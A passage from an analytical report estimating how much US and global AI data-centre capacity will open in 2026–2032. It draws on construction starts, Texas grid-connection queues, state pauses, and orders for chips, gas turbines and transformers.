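
If all three had started in September, the third quarter would have reached 10.0 GW, the decline would have been 14%, and October would have been an ordinary month of about 3.0 GW. Cleanview notes that the fourth quarter would set a record of about 14 GW if November and December match October's actual total, but that would require developers to start several more very large buildings.

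Developers also started fewer buildings in the third quarter, down from 96 to 65, while the average size rose slightly from 122 MW to 129 MW. The 8.4 GW they started was still 55% more than a year earlier, so the evidence so far suggests a pause in rapid growth, though another quarter of data would make this much clearer.

Cleanview's figures suggest that a typical building takes roughly two years from foundations to completion. Developers started about 57 GW over the past two years, almost exactly the amount still under construction. This estimate assumes that Cleanview counts a building as under construction until it is complete. CNN's Goldman gives a similar range of 18 to 24 months.

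Cleanview and SemiAnalysis both sell access to their data, so they have an interest in persuading customers that free estimates are unreliable. Their satellite images are harder to dispute than their forecasts, but outsiders cannot check most of the images or forecasts.

### The 2026 dispute over delays

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported figures from Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy projects. Of the roughly 12 GW of data-centre capacity due to open in the United States that year, only about 5 GW was under construction. Other news outlets soon claimed that developers would delay or cancel half of the year's data centres.

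Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline Climate's list probably consisted of large, publicly announced projects, many of them from inexperienced developers. Such projects fall behind schedule more often than those in the industry as a whole. Knuhtsen and colleagues' own forecasts of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that those companies and others lease.

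A summary of Sightline Climate's own research lends some support to their criticism. Projects with full or partial on-site generation make up less than 10% of the projects on its list but nearly half of the capacity, because a few very large campuses are planned to run without the grid. Delays at those campuses would greatly affect any percentage based on gigawatts.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction, but they do not say whether this figure covers only capacity due in 2026, as Sightline Climate's 5 GW does. If it does not, it could include buildings due in 2027, which Sightline Climate's figure excludes.

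A forecast that stays unchanged can still be wrong. The SemiAnalysis article cites its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but in June the only figure available to compare it with was CoreWeave's own target. The case of Core Scientific, a CoreWeave supplier, is better evidence of SemiAnalysis's accuracy. Core Scientific had promised 250 MW by the end of 2025, but satellite images of its campus in Denton, Texas, in October 2025 showed several buildings without cooling units. SemiAnalysis warned clients of a delay before CoreWeave reported its results.

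The growth in running capacity is hard to reconcile with a collapse in deliveries. On the previous section's estimates, AI capacity worldwide grew by 20–26 GW in the first eleven months of 2026. If half of that was in the United States, the country added 10–13 GW for AI alone, at least twice the 5 GW that Sightline Climate found under construction. These figures have a wide margin of error, and some of the new chips went into existing buildings.

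The two firms are partly answering different questions. Sightline Climate compares progress with the dates that developers announced, whereas SemiAnalysis predicts its own dates. SemiAnalysis had already moved many speculative projects to 2028 or later, so delays to those projects would not change its 2026 forecast. That forecast could be accurate even if half of all announced projects missed their dates.

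Investment banks also expect many projects to be late. CNN reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the AI capacity due between August 2026 and 2028 to open on time, compared with 72% of scheduled capacity historically. JPMorgan found that work had not begun on about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. Construction takes 18 to 24 months, so a building that had not been started by August 2026 would normally open in 2028 or later.

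Late capacity is still useful, but delay matters a lot when an industry is growing quickly. If developers plan to add twice as much capacity each year as the year before and every project slips by a year, they will add only half of what they planned in any given year. For a rapid deployment of AI, such a delay could matter almost as much as cancellation.

### What could open in 2027

Construction starts are the best guide to how much capacity will open in 2027, because most of the buildings opening that year must already be under construction. Cleanview's figures imply that developers started about 33 GW between July 2025 and June 2026: 5.4 GW in the first three months, about 16 GW over the next six and 11.7 GW in the last three. If construction takes 18 months, that 33 GW will open in 2027. If it takes two years, the 2027 total will be the roughly 22 GW started during 2025.

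A range of 22–33 GW for the United States is therefore reasonable before allowing for unusual delays. This range covers all kinds of data centre. Owners may need further months to fill the buildings with chips. SemiAnalysis's forecasts are not directly comparable because its *Datacenter Industry Model* counts IT power rather than facility power.

Some company plans would push the total towards or beyond the top of the range. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) report in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that Elon Musk aims to add 6–8 GW at SpaceX in 2027, and possibly more than 10 GW. They argue that the plan is credible. It would still require SpaceX to add several times the capacity of Colossus 2, its largest site, within a year.

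Projects with their own power plants are particularly uncertain. In June 2026 Cleanview found that developers had completed only 2 GW of these in the previous 18 months. It expected the total to reach 3 GW by the end of the year. Another 10 GW could open in 2027, but only if every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule.

The IEA tracks 93 AI factories worldwide by satellite and expects their combined capacity to grow from 17 GW to about 50 GW when complete, according to Tom's Hardware. The additional 33 GW or so would come from sites where construction is visible. The IEA gives no single completion date for the total, so a forecast for 2027 should include only part of that increase.

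### Local opposition and state pauses

A Gallup poll cited by CNN's Goldman found that 71% of Americans oppose data centres. Opponents object to the effects on electricity bills, water, air quality and the landscape. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition often stops early proposals but rarely stops a well-funded project once work is under way. Opposition can still cause long delays.

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle, faces several obstacles at once. Oracle planned to run the site on gas turbines split between two small power systems. The requested limit for each system was just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the higher-emitting system could produce 521 tons. They ordered a public hearing after receiving more than 7,000 comments.

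In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and chose fuel cells, which would emit far less. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029.

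Bans by local and state governments may affect many projects at once. By August, according to CNN's Goldman, New York and Texas had begun temporary pauses, and Texas has more planned capacity than any other state. These pauses weaken the argument Knuhtsen and colleagues made in June that moratoriums were unimportant because they applied mainly to places with few planned data centres. At the time, Maine's governor had vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and developers were planning less than 5 MW there.

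After the November elections, Cleanview counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause. These states have 41% of the country's planned capacity. Most of the promised pauses would apply to projects that have not started construction, so they threaten the capacity due in 2028 and later more than the 58 GW already under construction. A promise may lead to a short or narrow pause, or to none, and developers can move some projects to other states.

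### Turning a pipeline into expected capacity

Economists at the Federal Reserve have developed a simple way to forecast construction from lists of projects. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, use the share of projects that developers abandon, the time from plan to construction and the time from construction to completion. The same approach can convert a pipeline into gigawatts:

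expected capacity by a given date = sum over all stages of (capacity at that stage × chance of completion by that date)

Each project must appear only once, at the most advanced stage it has reached. The example below combines Aurora Energy's totals with Cleanview's figure for capacity under construction, and assumes that all 58 GW of it is part of Aurora Energy's 277 GW. That leaves 219 GW that has passed Aurora Energy's test but has no foundations or steel, and 503 GW with little more than an announcement. The chances of completion are assumptions.

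| Stage | Capacity | Chance by end of 2028 | Expected | Chance by end of 2032 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 58 GW | 80% | 46 GW | 95% | 55 GW |
| Site, permits or connection request | 219 GW | 10% | 22 GW | 45% | 99 GW |
| Announcement only | 503 GW | 0% | 0 GW | 5% | 25 GW |
| Total | 780 GW | | 68 GW | | 179 GW |

The 80% allows for some buildings started in late 2026 not being finished until after 2028. The 10% is based on the current rate of construction starts, about 10 GW a quarter. At that rate, developers would start roughly 20 GW more by spring 2027, which would be finished by the end of 2028 if construction takes 18 months.

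The 45% is less certain. *Data center power*, by the investment company Janus Henderson, forecasts that about 85 GW of new capacity will open by 2030, or about 60% of what utilities have signed or committed to supply for AI. The share should be lower for projects in the middle row because some have only requested a connection, although they also have two more years to finish.

The 2032 total is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW, but other reasonable assumptions would change it. Raising the chance for announced projects from 5% to 15% would add 50 GW, and lowering the chance in the middle row from 45% to 30% would remove 33 GW. The 2028 total depends less on these assumptions because two-thirds of it comes from buildings already under construction.

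State pauses would affect many projects at once, so errors may not cancel across the pipeline. If the nine states have 41% of the capacity in the middle row and pauses there prevent any of it from opening by the end of 2028, the expected total falls by 9 GW to 59 GW. A shortage of transformers or a fall in investment could have a similar effect nationwide.

The IEA expects AI to use 75% of the capacity that companies will add worldwide by 2030. At that share, about 51 GW of the 68 GW in the example would be for AI. This would more than double the 44 GW now running worldwide, even without new sites in other countries.

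## What do requests for grid connection count?

A request for a grid connection records how much power a developer would like to draw at a particular site, but it does not show that the developer has the money to build there. By late July 2026, large electricity users in Texas had requested 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the state's main grid has ever met. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), expects far less. Its outlook for 2032 implies only about a quarter of the new large-site demand in the forecast it was based on. Requests also leave out some real capacity, mainly at sites that generate their own electricity, but so far that capacity is small by comparison.

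### From request to live connection

A developer in Texas applies to the utility that owns the local transmission lines. The process then has four main steps:

1. The developer submits a request for a given amount of power at a given site. Filling out an information form has been enough to join the queue, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).
2. Engineers study whether the lines can carry the load and which upgrades it would need.
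3. The developer shows that it controls the site, puts up a deposit and signs a connection agreement.
4. ERCOT approves the site to draw power, a step known as energisation.

The first large cost is the deposit, which would be $50,000 per megawatt under rules that Texas regulators proposed in March 2026 (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*). A 1 GW campus would have to put up $50 million and could get back at most 20% of it. In November the regulators' staff also proposed a standard contract under which the customer would pay the full cost of its connection facilities. The customer's minimum bill would depend on the peak demand it had contracted for, so asking for more power than a site needs would cost money every month.

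Until 2026, ERCOT studied each project separately. Whenever a new project affected the same part of the network as earlier ones, their results became invalid, and ERCOT had to repeat the studies for those not yet live. An ERCOT vice president called this a "study doom loop", according to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). The process could handle 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025.

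In June 2026 regulators approved a different method, under which ERCOT will study projects of 75 MW or more in groups, divide the available grid capacity among them and reserve each project's share. ERCOT called the first group Batch Zero and planned to publish its transmission plan in autumn 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

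Even an energised site may not use all the power it asked for. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) lists 9,042 MW of large loads with approval to energise. The sites' individual peaks for the month add up to 3,883 MW, or 43% of the approved amount. Some of these sites had not opened, and others were still filling up.

### The queue in Texas

The Texas queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By late March 2026 it had reached about 410 GW, about 87% of it from data centres. The highest demand on record at the time was 85.5 GW. Much of the jump to 410 GW came from one utility, Oncor, which submitted many requests from its customers, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). The queue grew to 438 GW in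 June and 474 GW in late July.

ERCOT (2026) breaks down the April queue by stage.

| Stage in April 2026 | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Connection requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to energise but not operating | 3.2 GW | 1% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1% |

Nearly three-quarters of the capacity is in the top row, which combines capacity that had not reached the study stage with capacity that ERCOT had reviewed and not approved. The bottom row is capacity that is already running, so a queue total includes more than future sites.

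Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that 311 GW of the roughly 410 GW was phantom load, meaning capacity that developers will never build. This is close to the 321 GW without studies, but the two figures measure different things, since a serious project may have applied too recently to have studies and a project under review may never be built.

Another comparison supports the general size of their estimate. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) cites a count of roughly 100 GW of planned data-centre capacity in Texas. If data centres make up 90% of the 474 GW requested, their share is about 427 GW, more than four times that count. Removing the phantom load from the 410 GW also leaves about 100 GW.

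Texas has the best-documented queue, but speculative requests are a national problem. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that large-load queues across the United States totalled over a terawatt (1,000 GW) in June 2026, up from more than half a terawatt in December 2025. They consider the vast majority of that total highly speculative.

### Why requests exceed what developers will build

Some requests are duplicates for the same project. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* gives the example of one developer submitting five 1 GW applications. When applications are cheap, developers have little reason to withdraw duplicates, and speculators can apply in the hope of selling their place in the queue.

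Many requests are also for the power a campus will need at its final size. In March ERCOT was processing 137 new submissions totalling about 140 GW by 2036, an average of about 1 GW each. Since large campuses open one building at a time, a forecast for 2030 should include only part of that total, even if every project is genuine.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of sites, because one site can have several requests. Galaxy, a data-centre developer, has four at its Helios campus in Texas, for 800, 830, 1,000 and 1,000 MW. Each is for a separate stage, so the 3.6 GW total in the queue for the campus does not count any capacity twice. The 830 MW stage is due to energise in 2028, and the two 1,000 MW stages were still going through the connection process in autumn 2026.

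### What the queue leaves out

ERCOT's process generally does not cover sites with no grid connection. Such sites are becoming more common because grid connections can take 7–10 years in several American cities, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

Other sites generate part of their power and take the rest from the grid. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for example, runs on gas turbines, batteries and a partial grid connection. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power, the site would need about 1.5–1.7 GW at full load. The batteries can smooth sudden changes in the chips' demand, but they only store energy, so the turbines and the grid must cover the average load. Counting only the site's grid connection would miss the capacity that runs on the turbines.

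A project with on-site generation can still be in the queue. BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* reports that the power company NRG plans a 1.2 GW gas plant for a data centre in Texas, and that ERCOT has conditionally included the project in Batch Zero. It would therefore be wrong to subtract all on-site generation from a queue or to add all of it, because the right adjustment depends on whether each site also asked for grid power, and how much.

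Queues can also miss capacity that already has a connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies that sell or lease land that already has grid power, where a new data centre may not need a new request. Smaller sites may be missing too. The Texas queue covers loads of at least 75 MW, but a state survey in September also included 214 data centres that had asked for 25 to 75 MW, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Together those would need 5 to 16 GW.

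These omissions are much smaller than the phantom load, because developers have so far completed only a few gigawatts of data centres with their own power plants. That could change if many of the large off-grid campuses planned are built.

### One campus, four different totals

Suppose a developer plans a 1 GW campus that will generate half of its power on site. The developer has not chosen a location, so it applies to three utilities. The total across their queues depends on how much power it requests from each.

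| What the developer requests | Shown in queues | Data-centre capacity built | Normal draw from the grid at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW from each of three utilities, to have full backup | 3 GW | 1 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 0.5 GW from each of three utilities | 1.5 GW | 1 GW | 0.5 GW |
| 0.5 GW from one utility | 0.5 GW | 1 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Nothing, because it decides to generate all its power | 0 GW | 1 GW | 0 GW |

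The same campus can add between 0 and 3 GW to the queues. In the top row, a grid planner would need to discount the requests by 83% to find the normal draw from the grid, but someone estimating AI capacity would need to discount them by only 67%. A grid operator's demand forecast is therefore likely to understate data-centre capacity where many sites have their own power plants.

### How ERCOT discounts its forecast

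In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast, based on utilities' reports, that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. Large-load projects would add over 250 GW. Without new large loads, the peak would be about 100–110 GW, according to Texas Scorecard.

ERCOT itself said the forecast was too high. The forecast peak for summer 2026 was about 112 GW, while ERCOT's own estimate was 90.5–98 GW, as Utility Dive reports. Months later, on 22 July, demand set a record of 91.3 GW, about 20 GW below the forecast.

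In May ERCOT (2026) proposed two alternative ways to adjust the figures. One uses a historical realisation rate, which reflects how often large computing loads have gone on to draw power. In its simplest form the calculation is:

expected peak = demand without new large loads + requested large load × realisation rate

Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, told state senators in July that he expected a peak of roughly 175 GW by 2032, according to KERA News' *ERCOT* (2026). Subtracting the 100–110 GW leaves 65–75 GW for new large loads, or 25–28% of the amount in the preliminary forecast. This percentage is only inferred from the totals, because ERCOT was still reworking its method and had not issued a new official forecast.

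Part of the discount may reflect projects that open but draw less power than they requested. If new sites drew 80% of their capacity when the grid was busiest, 65–75 GW of demand would require 81–94 GW of capacity, plus any capacity that runs on its own power. A realisation rate from a period with far fewer applicants may also be a poor guide to today's queue. It could be too high if more requests are now speculative, or too low if the largest cloud companies now account for more of them.

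ERCOT's forecast has risen even after discounting. Crosier and colleagues report that its 2025 forecast included 33 GW of new demand from AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines by 2031. The new figure is about twice as large, though it runs to 2032 and covers all large loads.

After 2026, ERCOT's forecast will include only large loads that have signed a connection agreement. This will remove most phantom load, but it could make forecasts for the early 2030s too low, because many sites that will open then have not yet signed anything.

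Forecast demand can also exceed the available power supply. The consultancy Ascend Analytics estimated that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas would not have matching generation by 2030 (reported in Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). If so, even a developer with land and money may have to wait, use less power when demand is high or build its own power plant.

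Forecasts of data-centre demand affect other customers' bills too. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for the demand it expects in later years. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028. If some of those data centres never open, customers will have paid for unneeded capacity.

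### Senate Bill 6 and Batch Zero

Senate Bill 6, a Texas law passed in 2025, is meant to make speculative requests more expensive and easier to spot. Developers must prove that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the connection study and disclose duplicate requests. Large sites must also accept terms that let the grid operator cut their power use when supplies are tight.

The study fee does little to discourage spare applications for large projects. The minimum fee works out to about $1,300 per megawatt for a 75 MW site but only $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW campus. The proposed deposit of $50,000 per megawatt would be 500 times the minimum fee for the 1 GW campus, so it should discourage far more of these applications.

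Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed after the law introduced these requirements. The queue grew by about 184 GW between November 2025 and late March 2026, then by about 64 GW over the next four months, which is still fast. A burst of requests from one utility had inflated the earlier figure, and regulators had only proposed the connection standards in March, so it is too early to credit the law with most of the slowdown.

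ERCOT's sorting of projects for Batch Zero gives a clearer measure. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports the September results, which are conditional on further checks.

| Group | Projects | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

Base-load projects have mostly passed earlier studies, and ERCOT will not reduce their share of grid capacity in this round. Studied-load projects may get less than they asked for. The three groups add up to 496.5 GW, slightly more than the summer queue, so the two totals evidently cover somewhat different requests.

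ERCOT excluded 61% of the capacity, but most of the excluded data centres can apply in later batches, so that share is not an estimate of phantom load. Developers may not build everything in the top group either. That group totals 66.4 GW, more than the 58 GW of data centres under construction in the whole United States in November, so a large part of it must still be at the planning stage. Projects in the top group are much smaller on average than the rest, which suggests that the largest campuses tend to be the least advanced.

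### The pause on approvals

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to energise, so a developer could be unable to connect even a finished building.

Projects that did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the local community could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. ERCOT's survey had more than 250 questions, including some on how much of its own power a site would generate. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93% of 465 projects responded. The high response rate suggests that most of these projects still have an active developer, but it is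 weak evidence that they will go ahead, because answering questions costs much less than putting up a deposit.

In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December which projects remained eligible for Batch Zero. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

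The pause gives developers another reason to generate their own power. While companies can get environmental permits but not grid approvals, one with its own gas plant may be able to open a site in Texas sooner than one that depends on the grid. If many companies generate their own power, the queue will become a worse measure of the state's AI capacity.

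## What do orders for chips, turbines and buildings show?

Orders for chips, turbines and buildings are stronger evidence of what companies will build than applications for grid connections, because applications are cheap and orders cost billions of dollars. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. That could pay for 21–25 GW of AI data centres, but about two-fifths of the money is for 2027 or later, which leaves enough for 13–15 GW. The same gigawatt can also be counted more than once, because a laboratory, a cloud company, a developer and a chip maker can each report it.

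The kinds of order differ in how much the buyer stands to lose and how soon they add capacity.

| Evidence | What the buyer risks | Conversion to GW | When it adds capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Money already paid | Divide by the cost of 1 GW | The same year to about three years later |
| Chip supply contracts | Paying for parts it cannot sell | Multiply chips by the facility power each needs | Within months of delivery |
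| Turbine orders | Large advance payments | Rated output, minus spare units | Two to five years later |
| Turbine reservations | A reservation payment | As above, minus reservations that lapse | Later than firm orders |
| Building leases | Years of rent once the building is ready | Power stated in the lease | When the building opens |
| Cloud contracts | Agreed payments, if the customer can afford them | Divide by annual rent per GW and by contract length | Over the life of the contract |

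### From spending to gigawatts

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' own forecasts of their 2026 capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The total is $720–740 billion. The companies had already spent most of it, over $515 billion, by the end of September.

Older estimates of the cost of 1 GW of AI data-centre capacity, including chips, range from about $29 billion to $35 billion. Dividing $730 billion by those figures gives 21–25 GW.

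At $29–35 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would build only 17–21 GW of data centres. The four companies were expected to spend that much when Dylan Patel was interviewed for *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. The interviewer arrived at close to 50 GW because he compared the sum with the price of renting computing capacity, $10–13 billion per gigawatt per year, which covers only part of what a data centre costs.

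Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, replied that much of the money was for later years. Google, for example, was paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and building data centres for 2027. According to Mreža's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW*, analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley expect at least half of this year's spending by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to produce results in 2027 or later, but only about 10% of Google's. The table applies those shares to the midpoint of each company's forecast.

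| Company | 2026 spending | Capacity it could buy | Spending for 2026 capacity | Capacity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $530 billion | 15–18 GW | up to $265 billion | 8–9 GW |
| Google | $200 billion | 6–7 GW | $180 billion | 5–6 GW |
| Total | $730 billion | 21–25 GW | up to $445 billion | 13–15 GW |

The corrected total leaves out money that the companies spent in 2025 on capacity for 2026. Fitzgerald reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025. If they spent that amount in 2025 on capacity for 2026, it would add another 3–4 GW.

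Morgan Stanley expects the four companies to add about 20 GW in 2027, with roughly 7 GW at Google, 5 GW each at Amazon and Microsoft, and 4 GW at Meta. Mreža's headline figure of 34 GW also includes an earlier 14 GW, which the article describes as everything added since 2006. That seems too low, because the five largest cloud companies probably had about 14 GW of capacity for AI alone by the end of 2025. If "2006" is a misprint for 2026, the 14 GW would match the corrected total in the table.

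The four companies' spending also leaves out a large part of the market. Other customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026. But it includes some spending on things other than AI. Amazon's chief executive said only that "most" of its $220 billion would go towards AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

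### Why a gigawatt may now cost more

Cloud companies' spending is forecast to grow much faster than shipments of AI servers. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, the market research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to rise by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion. It expects worldwide shipments of AI servers to rise by 32%. TrendForce attributes the growth in spending partly to higher server prices, and partly to companies stockpiling scarce components and paying suppliers in advance.

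On those figures, spending per AI server has risen by more than half. The cost per gigawatt has probably risen less, because some of that spending is on stockpiles and advance payments for later capacity, and newer servers often draw more power. But estimates of the cost per gigawatt from before the price rises are probably too low. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the $445 billion in the table would buy about 10 GW instead of 13–15 GW.

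TrendForce's figures also allow a rough breakdown of the cost per gigawatt. It expects sales of AI servers to reach $479 billion in 2026. Worldwide AI capacity grew by an estimated 20–26 GW in the first eleven months of the year, or 22–28 GW at an annual rate. Dividing sales by annual growth in capacity gives $17–22 billion of servers per gigawatt. If the total is $29–35 billion per gigawatt, very roughly $12 billion is left for the building, cooling, power equipment and outside networks. The server share is uncertain because servers start operating some time after they are sold.

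### Chip supply as a ceiling

Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that $69 billion of this falls due by late January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027) and the rest later.

These commitments are strong evidence that Nvidia expects to make many more chips, because it would lose a lot of money if demand collapsed. However, they are not orders from its customers.

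The dollar total is a poor guide to gigawatts because Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, and memory has become more expensive. Nvidia's growth forecast is more useful. In August, its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling the next year, but Nvidia believed its suppliers could support growth of only about 70%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia raised its forecast to 75% in November, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

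An AI chip package depends on three main supply chains:

- Chip factories, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the processors.
- SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside them.
- Packaging companies join processors and memory on a base called a substrate.

Nvidia can ship only as much as its scarcest input allows. If, in one year, factories could make processors for 45 GW of data centres, packaging companies could handle 40 GW and memory makers could supply 35 GW, Nvidia could ship enough for only 35 GW. It is therefore paying to expand several stages of production at once. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes an agreement worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and plans by the substrate maker Kinsus to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present size.

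Chip output then limits how much data-centre power companies can put to use:

usable new capacity = the smaller of (facility power of new buildings) and (facility power that new chips need)

Suppose developers open 40 GW of powered AI data centres in a year, but manufacturers deliver only enough chips for 35 GW. About 5 GW of capacity would stay empty until more chips arrived. If the numbers were reversed, chips for 5 GW would sit in storage.

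New AI chips will probably need between 30 and 50 GW of power worldwide in 2027. If AI capacity grows by 22–28 GW in 2026 and chip supply then rises by 75% in 2027, the rate at which Nvidia expects its revenue to grow, the new chips would need 38–50 GW. But part of Nvidia's revenue growth will come from higher prices. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow by only 36% in 2027, while their sales value almost doubles. At that rate, the new chips would need 30–39 GW, or more if each server draws more power.

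The estimate for buildings is about the same. Construction starts suggest that 22–33 GW of data centres of all kinds could open in the United States in 2027. If three-quarters of that is for AI, and the United States accounts for half of the world's new AI capacity, the world would add 33–50 GW of AI capacity that year. The two estimates are too imprecise to show which total will be smaller.

Once chips reach a finished building, installation can be quick. Nvidia says its largest customers put the first systems from its newest generation, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

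### Turbines and transformers

Gas turbines generate electricity for the grid and, at some data centres, on site. Three manufacturers dominate the market, and all three have years of orders to fill.

| Manufacturer | Orders and reservations | Delivery dates | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | At least 130 GW expected by the end of 2026 | Selling slots for 2030, 2031 and some for 2032 | 30 GW a year by 2030 |
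| Siemens Energy | 90–100 GW expected by September 2026 | Full until fiscal 2028, with 2029 and 2030 filling up | Gradual increase to 2030 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35 GW of large turbines in August 2026 | Tight for 2029 and 2030 | Double its fiscal 2024 capacity by fiscal 2030 |

A firm order is stronger evidence than a slot reservation, which gives a customer a place in the production schedule before it signs a full contract. The largest totals include both. GE Vernova reported that its gas equipment orders and reservations grew from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. It forecasts at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*, and at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. At least 90 GW of the 150 GW would be firm orders, so reservations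 could make up as much as 40%. At 30 GW a year, 150 GW is five years of production, which fits the chief executive's statement that the company would then be sold out through 2032.

Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of firm orders at the end of March 2026. S&P Global reports that the company aims to turn reservations into orders within six to twelve months on average. So far customers seem to be following through. In the last quarter of 2025 Siemens Energy converted 12 GW of reservations into orders and took another 12 GW of new ones, according to a company statement that tEDmag reprinted.

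*Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026) covers only the company's largest models, so its figure is not directly comparable with the other two. *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese article about an interview with the head of Mitsubishi's American business, reports that contract prices have risen by about 20% in a year. Smaller turbines are also scarce, and Kawasaki, another Japanese manufacturer, has about five years of orders. The shortage has also brought the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia back to the United States (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

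The three totals in the table add up to roughly 260 GW, but only part of this is for AI. Siemens Energy's chief executive said in June that data centres accounted for about a quarter of its turbine orders (Steitz (2026), in *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises*). If the same share applied to all three totals, about 65 GW would be for data centres. Utilities also order turbines because they expect data centres to need more power from the grid, and it is unclear whether the quarter includes those orders.

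A site with no grid connection needs more than a gigawatt of turbines for each gigawatt of data centre, because some turbines must be kept in reserve while others are under repair. SoftBank has ordered slightly under 8 GW of turbines from GE Vernova for a single site in Ohio and has already paid more than half of the price. Its energy company, SB Energy, is developing about 4.25 GW of data-centre buildings in Ohio. If both projects are at the same campus, the extra turbines could serve as spares, power later buildings or generate electricity to sell to the grid. GE Vernova will not ship much of the equipment until 2028 and 2029.

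Orders for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the grid and the site, are harder to count because manufacturers usually report them by value and combine them with orders for other grid equipment. Orders at Siemens Energy's grid division grew by 14.5% to €24 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*, a Turkish report on its annual results. Gas turbine orders grew three times as fast.

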